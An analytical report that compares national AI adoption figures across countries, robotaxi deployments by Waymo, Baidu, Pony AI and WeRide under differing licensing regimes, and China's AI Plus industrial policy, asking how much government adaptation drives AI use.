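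The lists differ partly because Anthropic counts conversations whereas Microsoft counts people, and partly because programmers favor Claude. Coding made up 36% of all the conversations Appel and colleagues sampled and more than half of those from India, while people in countries with high use also used Claude for education, science and business. Two countries with the same share of users could therefore be getting quite different benefits from AI.

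A third method counts visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Misra and colleagues report that when World Bank researchers used it, Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. In countries that small, a few heavy users can raise the national average.

### Income, office jobs and computers

People in richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and AI user share, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% more income per person than another tends to have about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

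Singapore's income per person was about 34 times India's. Raised to the power of 0.7, that ratio predicts that Singaporeans would use Claude about 12 times as much as Indians. They used it about 17 times as much, so income predicts most of the gap and leaves a factor of about 1.4 for everything else, including policy.

Income predicts AI use less well among rich countries, where the share of people who use AI is mostly between 25% and 45% and differs little with income. Misra and colleagues estimate that 26.7% of people in Denmark and 25.4% in Jordan use AI, although Denmark's income per person is 15 times Jordan's.

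Part of the link with income comes from Microsoft's method, which multiplies by computers per person to estimate the share of people who use AI. Rich countries have more computers, and a country with few could not get a high user share even if everyone there used a chatbot on a phone, unless phones made up enough of its web traffic to offset the shortage. Anthropic's figures do not have this problem and also rise steeply with income, so the link is real, though it may be weaker than 0.83.

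Murugan and colleagues, who compared 141 countries, thought people might use AI where it suits their jobs. Their measure of national AI exposure predicts the share of people who use AI, but it added nothing once they accounted for income and the mix of jobs. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI could speed up half of an office worker's tasks and a tenth of everyone else's. The United States, where 61% of workers have office jobs, would score 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.1 = 0.34, while Mozambique, with 5%, would score 0.12. Since the half and the tenth are the same for every country, scores can differ only because the mix of jobs differs, so exposure is largely another measure of the share of office workers.

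*From Exposure to Adoption* examines workplaces in 35 European countries. It finds that, after accounting for the share of people who work at a computer all day, output per worker does not help explain where jobs suited to AI led to actual AI use. Income may therefore matter mainly because more workers in richer countries already use computers. But 35 countries is a small sample for separating two factors that usually go together, and Europe has no very poor countries.

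In poor countries the obstacles come earlier. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 follow people through four steps:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Among people with basic digital skills, about 39% use AI in the Global North and 32% in the Global South. The North's rate is 1.2 times the South's in this group, compared with 1.8 times overall. So roughly two thirds of the gap comes from missing electricity, internet connections and digital skills.

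Misra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the 15 countries with the lowest internet coverage for which they had good data. Only 9% of working-age people there used AI, against 17% across all 111 countries in the comparison. Among people who were online, use was slightly higher in the 15 countries (23%) than in the rest (20%). In Zambia, the share was 12% overall and 34% among people online.

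Misra and colleagues infer that people in these countries lack access rather than interest. This is probably right in part, but the first people online in a poor country tend to be young, urban and well educated, and those who follow may use AI less. Some of the figures for people online are also distorted by how they were calculated. The table shows 55% of Burundi's internet users using AI, which would put it ahead of Norway. Misra and colleagues had too little data on Burundi, so they gave it the East African average of 6.4% and divided this by the very small share of Burundians who are online.

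Electricity and internet access are the strongest evidence in these statistics that governments influence AI use, since public utilities, regulators and subsidies strongly influence who gets them. But a country's coverage today reflects decades of spending, so it shows little about whether the present government could adapt quickly to AI.

### Do better governments have more AI users?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the high rankings of the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. It lists these countries' policies but does not check whether lower-ranked countries had similar ones.

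None of the statistical results above includes a measure of how well a government works. The obvious test would be to add one, such as the government effectiveness score that the World Bank compiles largely from surveys and expert assessments:

user share = a + b × income + c × office jobs + d × computer use + e × government effectiveness

If e were clearly above zero, countries with better governments would have more AI users than others with the same income, jobs and computers. Two problems make the estimate of e less informative than it looks.

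Richer countries tend to have better governments, so the data contain few rich countries with bad governments or poor countries with good ones. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of r, the standard error of each one's estimated effect is 1 ÷ √(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That factor is 1.7 at a correlation of 0.8 and 2.3 at 0.9. With a hundred or so countries, a study could easily fail to detect a moderate effect of government quality.

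The other problem is that good government may be one reason a country is rich and has computers in its offices. Holding income and computers constant therefore removes part of government's effect and probably understates its role. Leaving them out probably overstates it, because the estimate then includes the effects of wealth in general.

The ranking gives little support to a simple version of the claim. In the first quarter of 2026, Denmark was 22nd with 31.2%, one place behind the United States and three behind Hungary. Finland was 28th in late 2025, just behind Bulgaria. Few people would say that Hungary and Bulgaria have more capable administrations than Denmark and Finland. Microsoft's treatment of missing data might explain some of this, because it pulls Denmark towards the world average if Danes are especially reluctant to share data. Still, a government can be very capable without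 its citizens being especially quick to use chatbots.

The other evidence that government matters is the World Bank's list of 24 overperformers, but the list is partly circular and concerns preparation for AI rather than its use. Microsoft's estimates can be used to check whether people in those countries also use AI more.

| Overperformer | Income per person | AI user share, first half of 2025 | Countries with similar incomes |
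|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $84,734 | 58.6% | Norway 45.3%, Qatar 35.7% |
| Malaysia | $11,379 | 18.3% | Dominican Republic 22.0%, Brazil 15.6%, China 15.4% |
| Rwanda | $1,010 | 6.1% | Gambia 10.6%, Lesotho 8.8% |

Singapore is far ahead of its peers in AI use, Malaysia is in the middle of its group, and Rwanda is behind. Ghana, another overperformer, has no estimate of its own because Misra and colleagues gave it the West African average. Three countries are weak evidence, and a law passed in 2021 might not have an effect until 2030. But Rwanda shows how good rules can coexist with low use, since only about a third of Rwandans were online and a privacy law doesn't give people internet access.

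Misra and colleagues are reassured that their five leading countries are all in the top 20 of several other AI rankings, including one of government readiness. This is weak confirmation. One of the rankings they mention covers only 36 countries, so more than half of them are in the top 20.

### Why is Singapore so far ahead?

Misra and colleagues make separate estimates only for countries with at least two million people, which excludes Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. Luxembourg would otherwise be the natural country to compare with Singapore, because both are small and rich and have a national AI exposure of 0.37. Their jobs therefore suit AI equally well, so any difference in use would have to come from something else.

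Norway, Qatar and the United States are the next best comparison because their incomes per person are close to Singapore's. In the second quarter of 2026, Singapore was 15 points ahead of Norway, 21 ahead of Qatar and 31 ahead of the United States. Government may be responsible for some of these gaps, but there are several other possible explanations.

Singapore does business in English, the language in which AI models have worked best. So do the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United States, where the shares of people using AI were 43.7%, 44.1% and 33.0%. English may help, but it cannot explain most of the gap.

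Singapore is also a city, while the other countries have farms and small towns. Yet even in the metropolitan counties of the United States, only about a third of people use AI, so living in or near a city does not bring Americans close to Singapore's level. Appel and colleagues found that people in Washington, DC, a city full of graduates and offices, used Claude 3.8 times as much as their share of the population would suggest. This variation occurred under one federal government, so a difference in AI use between two places does not necessarily come from a difference between their governments.

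Most residents of Singapore and the UAE are foreigners, including bankers and engineers, who probably use AI a lot, and builders and domestic workers, who probably use it less. A state that chooses many of its residents by occupation can raise its user share without changing its infrastructure, rules or public services. This mix of workers also makes Microsoft's estimates less reliable, because its method spreads office workers' extra laptops over the whole population. A user share of 73.3% in a country with so many manual workers suggests either that many of them use chatbots on their phones or that the estimate is too high.

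Trust in AI may be the most important rival explanation. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. People who expect AI to cheat them or take their job have a reason to avoid it. Low trust could explain why the United States ranks so low even though it is rich, well connected and home to most of the leading developers.

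But trust in AI in Western Europe averaged about the same as in the United States, according to Microsoft, and nearly half of working-age people in France and Ireland use AI. Either these countries are well above the European average on trust or people use AI without trusting it much. Using AI can also build trust, since people who find a chatbot helpful may come to trust it. A single survey cannot show which came first. Researchers would need to ask the same questions for several years and see whether use grew faster in the countries that started out more trusting.

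Microsoft thinks the UAE's government created the country's trust in AI by appointing a minister for AI in 2017 and using the technology in public services long before ChatGPT. If so, governments matter partly because they can build trust, and the UAE government's most useful contribution was to make AI familiar rather than to reorganise infrastructure around it.

### When a better model arrives

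In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model and a free chatbot. China's user share then rose from 8% to 20% within months, the sharpest rise in Misra and colleagues' data, while the American share stayed at around 25%. The Chinese figures are incomplete, but it is hard to think of another event that would explain the timing.

DeepSeek also did well where American models were hard to get. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. People in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions, helped by its price and by partnerships with Chinese firms such as Huawei. Hardly anyone used it in Israel and South Korea, which had good alternatives. Access to a good model can therefore matter a great deal, and a country without one may gain quickly from building its own, although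 Belarus and Cuba relied on a foreign model.

South Korea is the hardest case to classify. Its AI use rose from 25.9% to 40.6% in the year to mid-2026, the largest rise of any country, and it climbed from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft attributes the rise to new government policies, AI models that were much better in Korean, and a craze for AI-generated pictures.

OpenAI's models improved from a score of 16 on the Korean university entrance exam with GPT-3.5 to 75 with GPT-4o and 100 with GPT-5. OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all users in April 2025 and released GPT-5 in August. That April, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media, and millions of people tried AI for the first time to make one. Microsoft reports that many of them went on to use it for other things.

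Much of the rise came before the government's main steps, which Microsoft dates to between July and November 2025, when South Korea set up a cross-ministry committee on AI strategy and put new law and school plans in place. Microsoft reports that the number of Korean AI users grew by more than 80% between October 2024 and the end of 2025, which implies that the user share rose from about 17% to 30.7%. The share had already reached 25.9% in the first half of 2025, so about nine of the fourteen points came before the policies. Appel and colleagues' data support this, since Koreans were already among the heaviest users of Claude in August 2025.

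South Korea gained another ten points in the first half of 2026, more than any other country in the table above, and the government may deserve more of the credit for this later gain. But OpenAI and its competitors also kept improving their models during that time, and Microsoft does not try to separate the two effects.

Other countries in the region give some idea of how better models affected AI use independently of government policy. Twelve of the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest between mid-2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Japan, Thailand, Laos, Iran and Mongolia. These countries have very different governments, which are unlikely to have all become good at AI policy in the same nine months. The models' improvement in Asian languages is a simpler explanation, although small gains produce high growth rates in a country like Laos, where only about 6% of people used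 AI to begin with.

Japan is the closest match to South Korea. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of general knowledge questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English, but GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Japan's user share grew by 48% in the year to mid-2026 and South Korea's by 57%, compared with about 25% in the United States and worldwide. If models' better Japanese explains Japan's faster growth, their better Korean could explain most of South Korea's, and Korean policy would account for only the modest difference between the two countries. Japan also introduced AI policies that year, so government may have contributed to its growth too.

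## Robotaxi deployments compared: adapting roads, rules or vehicles

Robotaxis allow a closer comparison than these national averages. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in American cities. Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs the Apollo Go service, and two younger Chinese companies, Pony AI and WeRide, operate in China and abroad. All four companies use Level 4 systems, which drive without human backup inside a defined area. Before such a car can carry passengers, somebody has to adapt the roads, the rules or the car, and governments differ in how much of that work they do.

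### Two ways through a junction

Vehicle-road-cloud integration is China's method of linking self-driving cars to roadside sensors, traffic signals and a city computing platform. Suppose that a robotaxi approaches a junction at 50 km/h on a green light, and a bus in the next lane hides a delivery scooter whose rider is about to cross on red. At a fully equipped junction, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

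1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) on poles around the junction detect the scooter.
2. A computer in a roadside cabinet merges their readings into one list of road users, with a position, speed, direction and time for each.
3. The signal controller adds the colour of every light and the number of seconds until it changes.
4. A roadside unit, which is a short-range radio, broadcasts all of this several times a second.
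5. A receiver in the robotaxi checks that the message is genuine and places the scooter on the car's own map.
6. The driving software compares the message with the readings from the car's own sensors, and the car brakes.
7. The cabinet also sends its data to the city platform, which can retime the lights or warn drivers further away about a blocked lane.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, then needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the bus hides the scooter until the car is 15 metres away, the car hits the scooter at nearly 30 km/h unless it has roadside data, which lets it start braking much earlier and stop in time.

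Waymo instead relies on the car, which compares what its own cameras, radar and lidar detect with a detailed map the company made beforehand. The car cannot detect a scooter behind a bus, but it can slow down wherever something blocks its view. In the example, a car passing the bus at 42 km/h could stop within 15 metres. If the bus hid the scooter until the car was 8 metres away, the safe speed would be about 29 km/h. The roadside equipment therefore saves the passenger some time, but it prevents a collision only if the car would otherwise have driven too fast for what its sensors could detect.

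The main argument against depending on roadside sensors is that they break and many junctions will never have them, so an operator has to build a car that is safe without them. Once it has, roadside data adds fairly little. Liability is also a problem, because if a roadside unit reports a green light when the signal is red, the operator, the equipment maker and the city could each blame the others. Supporters of the Chinese method reply that one set of sensors can serve thousands of vehicles, including ordinary cars with a receiver, and that the city can use the same data to manage traffic.

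Adapting vehicles also requires infrastructure, but the company pays for most of it. Waymo needs depots, chargers, mobile coverage and staff who help cars remotely when they get stuck. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides, according to data Waymo must report to its Californian regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although the cars drove 18% further, so Waymo will probably need more of this help as it grows.

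### What China built and what it cost

In 2024, China chose 20 cities to pilot vehicle-road-cloud integration. Chinese cities have opened more than 35,000 km of roads to self-driving tests, but this is a legal step and doesn't mean the roads have any equipment. In mid-2024 the industry ministry counted about 8,700 roadside units on some 32,000 km of test roads, or one every 3.7 km. A unit's radio usually reaches a few hundred metres, so most of those roads must have been out of range.

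The equipment is expensive. In 2024 Beijing invited bids to design a system for about 6,000 junctions at a planned cost of 9.9 billion yuan, or about 1.6 million yuan per junction. According to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, Baidu's sixth-generation robotaxi costs 204,600 yuan. Equipping one junction would therefore cost about as much as eight robotaxis. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of the roads, because Beijing's budget includes a data network and the equipment would also serve other vehicles. It still shows why a company whose cars can drive without roadside equipment has little reason to wait for the city to install it.

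The cities also started before they had a common standard. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese motoring news service, reported in January that a draft standard for grading roadside equipment on urban roads was ready for public comment. It would apply the same grades in all 20 pilot cities, so a carmaker would know what data to expect from a junction of a given grade. Its backers consider ten functions ready for wide use, including traffic-light information and automatic braking to avoid a collision. Zhang Jianyong, chairman of the state-owned carmaker BAIC, asked for unified standards and for clearer liability rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person who can take over.

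Some of the criticism comes from people who work on the programme. Internet Info Agency (2026) also covered an April industry forum, where speakers named standards, road access and data sharing as bottlenecks, and the industry still had problems with technology, cost and operations. Nanjing had built its city platform but had yet to extend the equipment to more roads. FAW Hongqi, another state-owned carmaker, announced that it would equip its vehicles for the system. Until many more carmakers do so, few drivers can receive what the roadside units broadcast.

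Deployments abroad give the best clue to how much robotaxis depend on this equipment. Baidu started fully driverless commercial service in Dubai in the second quarter of 2026 (Baidu, 2026). Pony AI began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb in September with nobody at the wheel, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Neither city belongs to the Chinese programme. Unless both have quietly installed compatible equipment, Chinese robotaxis can drive without such equipment, and in China they probably use it as a supplement at most.

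### Licences in Shanghai

A robotaxi company also needs permission to drive on a road, to leave the driver's seat empty, to charge a fare and to add more cars. 虎嗅 points out that each permission affects how much a service can earn in a given city. A working licensing system is infrastructure in the same practical sense as a traffic light, and running one takes state capacity because someone has to examine the cars, set conditions and check that companies comply.

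Shanghai licenses self-driving vehicles in stages. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) describes three main licences. The first lets a company test on public roads, the second lets it offer taxi rides with a safety officer on board, and the third allows fully commercial service. In 2025 the city licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies, but only 192, from 13 companies, had the demonstration licences needed to carry passengers. Those vehicles completed about 556,000 orders.

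Dividing by a full year gives a low figure:

556,000 ÷ (192 vehicles × 365 days) ≈ 8 orders per vehicle per day

However, Shanghai issued its first demonstration licences at an AI conference that opened on 26 July 2025, so the vehicles had at most 159 days:

556,000 ÷ (192 vehicles × 159 days) ≈ 18 orders per vehicle per day

The second figure is more realistic but could be too high or too low. The city does not report when each vehicle got its licence. If the average vehicle worked for only 100 days, the rate would be about 29. If the total includes rides from before July under some earlier arrangement, the rate would be lower than 18. The orders also include rides with a safety officer on board, so not all of them were driverless.

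Road access was not limiting Shanghai's robotaxis. By the end of 2025 the city had opened 5,239 km of test roads across about a third of its area. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai aims for global leadership in autonomous driving* (2026) sets 2027 targets that include a test area of 2,000 square kilometres and more than 5,000 km of roads within it, both of which the city had roughly met when it published them in January. The passenger target, more than 6 million people a year in Level 4 vehicles, is much harder to meet. It would take about 900 taxis, each completing 18 orders a day with one passenger per order. The city had licensed 192 taxis to carry passengers, although buses will also count towards the target.

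Pony AI's experience in Guangzhou is similar. The company used to run separate services in the city centre and in Nansha, a district to the south. In April 2026 it obtained a demonstration licence that allowed it to serve more of the centre. It has since joined the two areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, so passengers can ride between them. New cars contributed to the growth, but where they could operate depended on the licence.

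Each Chinese city makes these decisions itself, so a company has to start again in the next one. 虎嗅 argues that Baidu's 30 cities are at very different stages, from road tests to service without a safety officer, and that the company has not yet proved it can repeat its early success in Wuhan cheaply elsewhere. A company can also lose permission, as Baidu in effect did when it had to suspend its Wuhan service after several cars stopped on the road in March 2026. Shanghai and its neighbours in the Yangtze River Delta hope to recognise each other's test results, which would spare companies some of the repetition. Governments are also setting national rules. China approved a mandatory safety standard in August 2026, as 潘 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？*, and Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

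### State by state in the United States

The American federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states decide who may drive on their roads. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. In Arizona, a company mainly has to certify that its cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and barred its cities from making their own rules, though a 2025 law added a requirement for state authorisation. Florida has allowed them since 2019.

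If light rules were the main cause of rapid growth, Waymo's largest fleets would be in Arizona, Texas and Florida. The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on estimates that Bloomberg made around the beginning of September 2026. Added up by state, they give these totals:

| State | Where Waymo runs | Estimated robotaxis |
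|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco area, Los Angeles | over 2,100 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | over 500 |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | over 450 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando | over 250 |

These totals leave out San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo had only just opened. California has the most demanding rules of the four and well over half of the cars, but this does not mean that strict rules attract robotaxis. Waymo has its headquarters there, its engineers know the roads, and San Francisco and Los Angeles have many people who can afford taxis.

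The timing of Waymo's launches strengthens the case that permission matters. In mid-August 2026 the Californian commission allowed the company to expand across the San Francisco and Los Angeles regions and into Sacramento and San Diego. By 2 September it was opening rides in San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The San Diego service came within about three weeks of the approval, so Waymo must have prepared the cars and maps in advance. The missing permit was probably what kept it from carrying paying passengers there until August.

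But an approval only raises the limit on where a company may operate. Hubbard found that the area in Waymo's Californian filing grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Waymo's rides in the state still fell by 3% from the second quarter to the third, partly because the company kept its cars off freeways until the end of July. Waymo has said that it will expand gradually. In October it added territory in both strict and lenient states within a week. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists Los Angeles, San Diego and the San Francisco area alongside Nashville and Orlando.

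Texas shows that legal permission alone does not guarantee early deployment. State law has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Waymo did not open to riders in Austin until 2025. For most of those eight years, either the technology was not good enough for a company to operate there, or a company that could have done so preferred to start elsewhere.

### Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority builds roads, regulates taxis, licenses self-driving vehicles and negotiates with robotaxi companies. In the United States, several agencies and companies do much of this work separately. The authority wants a quarter of all journeys in Dubai to be driverless by 2030. Abu Dhabi also has a transport authority that can both plan and license a service. In either emirate, a company can therefore settle its operating area, pick-up points and fares with one office.

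WeRide had about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East at the end of October 2026, up from about 400 three months earlier, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company aims to cover all of central Abu Dhabi and central Dubai by the end of the year. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet during the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

If nearly all of WeRide's 600 cars are in the United Arab Emirates, which has about 11 million people, the country has about 55 robotaxis per million residents from that company alone. Waymo's estimated fleet of at least 3,600 comes to about 11 per million Americans. The Emirates would therefore be ahead of the United States as a whole, but well behind its best-served city, San Francisco, whose area has about 150 per million.

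The United Arab Emirates is the clearest support for the claim that adaptation matters more than inventing the technology. No Emirati company makes a leading robotaxi system, yet residents of Abu Dhabi and Dubai can order a driverless taxi, while people in New York, Chicago and most of China cannot. The authorities made this possible by licensing foreign companies and letting local partners pay for the vehicles. WeRide, for example, supplies the driving system and remote support, and its partners provide the fleet and do most of the other work.

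Both emirates are also easy places to start. They have wide modern roads, little rain, high incomes and high demand for taxis. Their governments can decide quickly because few people can block them, which is a political advantage as much as an administrative one. Other governments without a developer of their own have moved more slowly. In September 2026, Spain granted its first national Level 4 licence for passenger cars to WeRide, Uber and their partner AVOMO. The licence covers testing, and the companies are only now starting to map Madrid. Hong Kong has issued permits for tests with nobody on board, which Baidu is running on the airport island.

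### Fleets and rides compared

Companies tend to publish the figures that suit them and define those figures differently. The table below shows the most comparable ones.

| | Waymo | Baidu | Pony AI | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | at least 3,600 (outside estimate, September 2026) | not published | 2,768 (30 September 2026) | over 2,300 (31 October 2026) |
| Cities | 13 metropolitan areas with public driverless service | 30, including cities with tests only | target of 20 by the end of 2026 | no comparable total |
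| Distance driven, third quarter of 2026 | about 80 million km | about 34 million km | not published | not published |
| Latest count of driverless rides | 4.08 million in California, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4 million in all cities, fourth quarter of 2025 | not published | not published |
| Rides per vehicle per day | about 21 in California | cannot be worked out | not published | 21 in China |

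Distance is the fairest measure for comparing Waymo and Baidu, because both report it for the whole company and for the same months. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's distance as 50 million miles (about 80 million km) a quarter, more than twice Baidu's. Both companies' totals include much driving that earns nothing. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger on board, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Baidu's total includes test drives and cars with a safety officer, and only about 240 million of the 350 million km it had accumulated by August were fully driverless.

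Ride counts are harder to compare. Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides for the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of more than 300,000 in one week. Its release for the second quarter of 2026 has no ride count, and coverage of the third quarter reports only that driverless orders in Shenzhen grew 170% over the previous quarter. 虎嗅 notes that Baidu does not disclose how many cars it has in Shenzhen or how many orders each one completes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars became busier or Baidu added more. Baidu's rides in late 2025 and Waymo's Californian rides in mid-2026 are similar in number, but the counts are nine months apart and Waymo's covers a single state.

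Baidu's fleet size can only be estimated roughly. Waymo's Californian cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, or about 277 km per car per day if there were 2,100 of them. At that rate, Baidu would need about 1,300 cars to cover 34 million km. It probably has more, because traffic in Chinese city centres is slow and some of its cars only run tests.

Waymo's 4.08 million Californian rides in 92 days amount to about 21 per car per day for a fleet of 2,100, and about 24 in September, its busiest month. The true rate is lower if the fleet is larger than 2,100, which is Bloomberg's minimum. Herger asks in the title whether Waymo makes four million trips a month. California accounts for only 1.5 million, so the 1,500 or so cars elsewhere would each have to complete about 55 rides a day to reach that total. That is hardly possible, so the real total must be much smaller.

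WeRide also reports 21 rides per vehicle per day in China, but its revenue there seems too low for that rate to apply to its whole Chinese fleet. Its robotaxi revenue in the quarter was a little over 100 million yuan, of which more than 90% came from abroad, leaving roughly 10 million yuan from China. A car that completes 21 rides a day at 15 yuan each takes in about 29,000 yuan in a quarter, so about 350 such cars would bring in 10 million yuan. WeRide has some 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, and most of them are presumably in China. Either many of these cars do not carry paying passengers, or fares are very low, or partners keep much of the money.

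Shanghai's 18 orders per vehicle a day is close to the figure of 21 for both California and WeRide's Chinese cars. These rough figures suggest that a robotaxi in regular passenger service completes around 20 rides a day, even in different cities. Total rides would then differ mainly because of how many cars are in regular service, which is fewer than a company owns. In Shanghai, one in five licensed vehicles was in regular service.

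### Which adaptation best tracks the pace

Of the three kinds of adaptation, roadside equipment is the least closely related to the pace of rollout. Waymo doesn't use it and drives more than twice as far as Baidu, and the Chinese companies are growing quickly in places outside the Chinese programme. Within China, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Wuhan are all pilot cities and all have robotaxis. But they are also large cities with many taxi passengers and local governments that were keen to license the industry and may have installed the equipment out of the same enthusiasm.

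Vehicle capability best explains when robotaxis appeared. Texas and Florida had permissive laws for years before Waymo used them, and services multiplied within a short time in the United States, China and the Gulf without coordination between their governments. Capability also explains why a handful of companies do nearly all of the driving. It explains less well why one city has a service and another does not, because the same company can usually offer the same car to both.

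Licensing best explains which places get robotaxis first. San Diego got its service soon after an approval, Pony AI's area in Guangzhou grew after another, and Shanghai had hundreds of cars on its roads that were not allowed to carry passengers. A government can therefore delay robotaxis almost indefinitely by refusing a licence, but granting one brings them forward only if a company has a working car and expects to earn money. In this industry, state capacity matters mostly through how quickly and competently a government issues licences, and much less through construction.

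Even this conclusion rests on cities that the companies chose. Pony AI says that it focuses abroad on markets with high taxi fares. Such choices can mislead. Suppose a company scores each city on demand and on how hard it is to get permission, and enters if the demand score is at least 3 points higher than the difficulty score.

| City | Demand | Difficulty of permission | Difference | Company enters? |
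|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| R | 6 | 5 | 1 | no |
| S | 3 | 2 | 1 | no |

Cities Q and R have the same demand, but only Q, which has easier rules, gets robotaxis, so the rules matter. A study of only the cities with robotaxis would include P and Q but leave out R. P has stricter rules than Q but probably a larger fleet because of its high demand, so strict rules would appear harmless or even helpful. California's position in the American table could arise in this way.

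The approvals have the same problem. Waymo asked to expand in California when it had cars ready and expected the commission to agree, so the speed of the San Diego launch reflects the company's preparation as well as the permit. The most informative cities would be those like R and S, where a company looked at the rules and the likely fares and decided not to apply, but company filings do not list them. There are also too few cities to separate the causes statistically. Dubai and Abu Dhabi combine quick licensing with high incomes, good weather and new roads, and no comparable city has quick licensing without the other three.

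## Industrial policy tested by natural experiments

Industrial policy is government action that steers investment or adoption toward chosen technologies or sectors. It sometimes allows a fairer comparison than robotaxis do, because companies do not always choose where it applies.

### Building AI and using it

Governments can subsidise the building of AI, including chip factories, data centres and the training of new models. They can also encourage people to use it by training workers or covering part of the cost when a small factory installs AI software. The claim that adaptation matters more than frontier models is about use, so evidence that subsidies produced more data centres does little to support it.

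The United States mostly leaves AI adoption to private firms. The CHIPS and Science Act gives chip factories billions of dollars, but no federal programme of similar size helps ordinary firms adopt AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said slow adoption in large, established organisations was holding back the benefits of AI. It mainly proposed schemes that let companies test AI under relaxed rules, along with common standards and training. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government their chatbots for a dollar, so the companies were subsidising the government's adoption.

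President Lee Jae-myung proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in South Korea's 2026 budget, with 2.6 trillion for bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services and 7.5 trillion for training specialists and building infrastructure. In 2025 the government also started a contest among Korean companies to build a national AI model. As with Korea's earlier measures, national figures on AI use cannot show how much of any change comes from this spending and how much from better models.

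### How AI Plus works

China has the most explicit plan for using AI. Its cabinet, the State Council (2025), published the "AI Plus" policy on 26 August 2025. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and international cooperation. Its proposals include AI-driven crop breeding, help with medical diagnosis, automated government paperwork and supervision of public tenders. The government aims for the penetration of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

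The State Council did not explain what these are percentages of. If a household counts once it owns a phone with a built-in AI assistant, people could meet most of the target just by replacing their old phones. If a hospital counts only once its doctors work with AI agents every day, 90% by 2030 would be very ambitious. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, regards the numbers as aspirations, not performance indicators.

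Vague targets can still have an effect. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes a "call-and-response" between the national leadership and everyone below it. The leadership signals that a technology is a priority, and local officials look for ways to act on it because they expect better evaluations and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow the subsidies. After China's national AI plan of 2017, for example, a police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

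AI Plus has followed a similar course. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, in charge of coordination and told each region to adapt the plan to local conditions. In December 2025, Chongqing's municipal government (2025) published its own version, which aims for 70% penetration by 2026 and 80% by 2027, compared with a national target of 70% by 2027. The city named the bureaus responsible for each task and put its executive vice-mayor in charge of coordinating them. It also changed how it assesses state-owned companies. It now adds AI spending booked as research back to their profits, so managers no longer look worse for spending the money.

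Xiamen's city government published a list of more than 100 possible government uses of AI with a contact for each, apparently so that companies can offer to supply them, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the list. Most of the uses are mundane, such as catching errors in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but several would be used for surveillance. Fortune reported in April 2026 that some local governments subsidise "one-person companies", businesses that solo entrepreneurs build on AI agents.

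### What officials have counted so far

According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the planning commission puts the penetration of AI in China's key industries at more than 80%. Xinhua does not define penetration, so a steelworks that uses one AI camera to inspect one product might count the same as one that has reorganised its whole production line.

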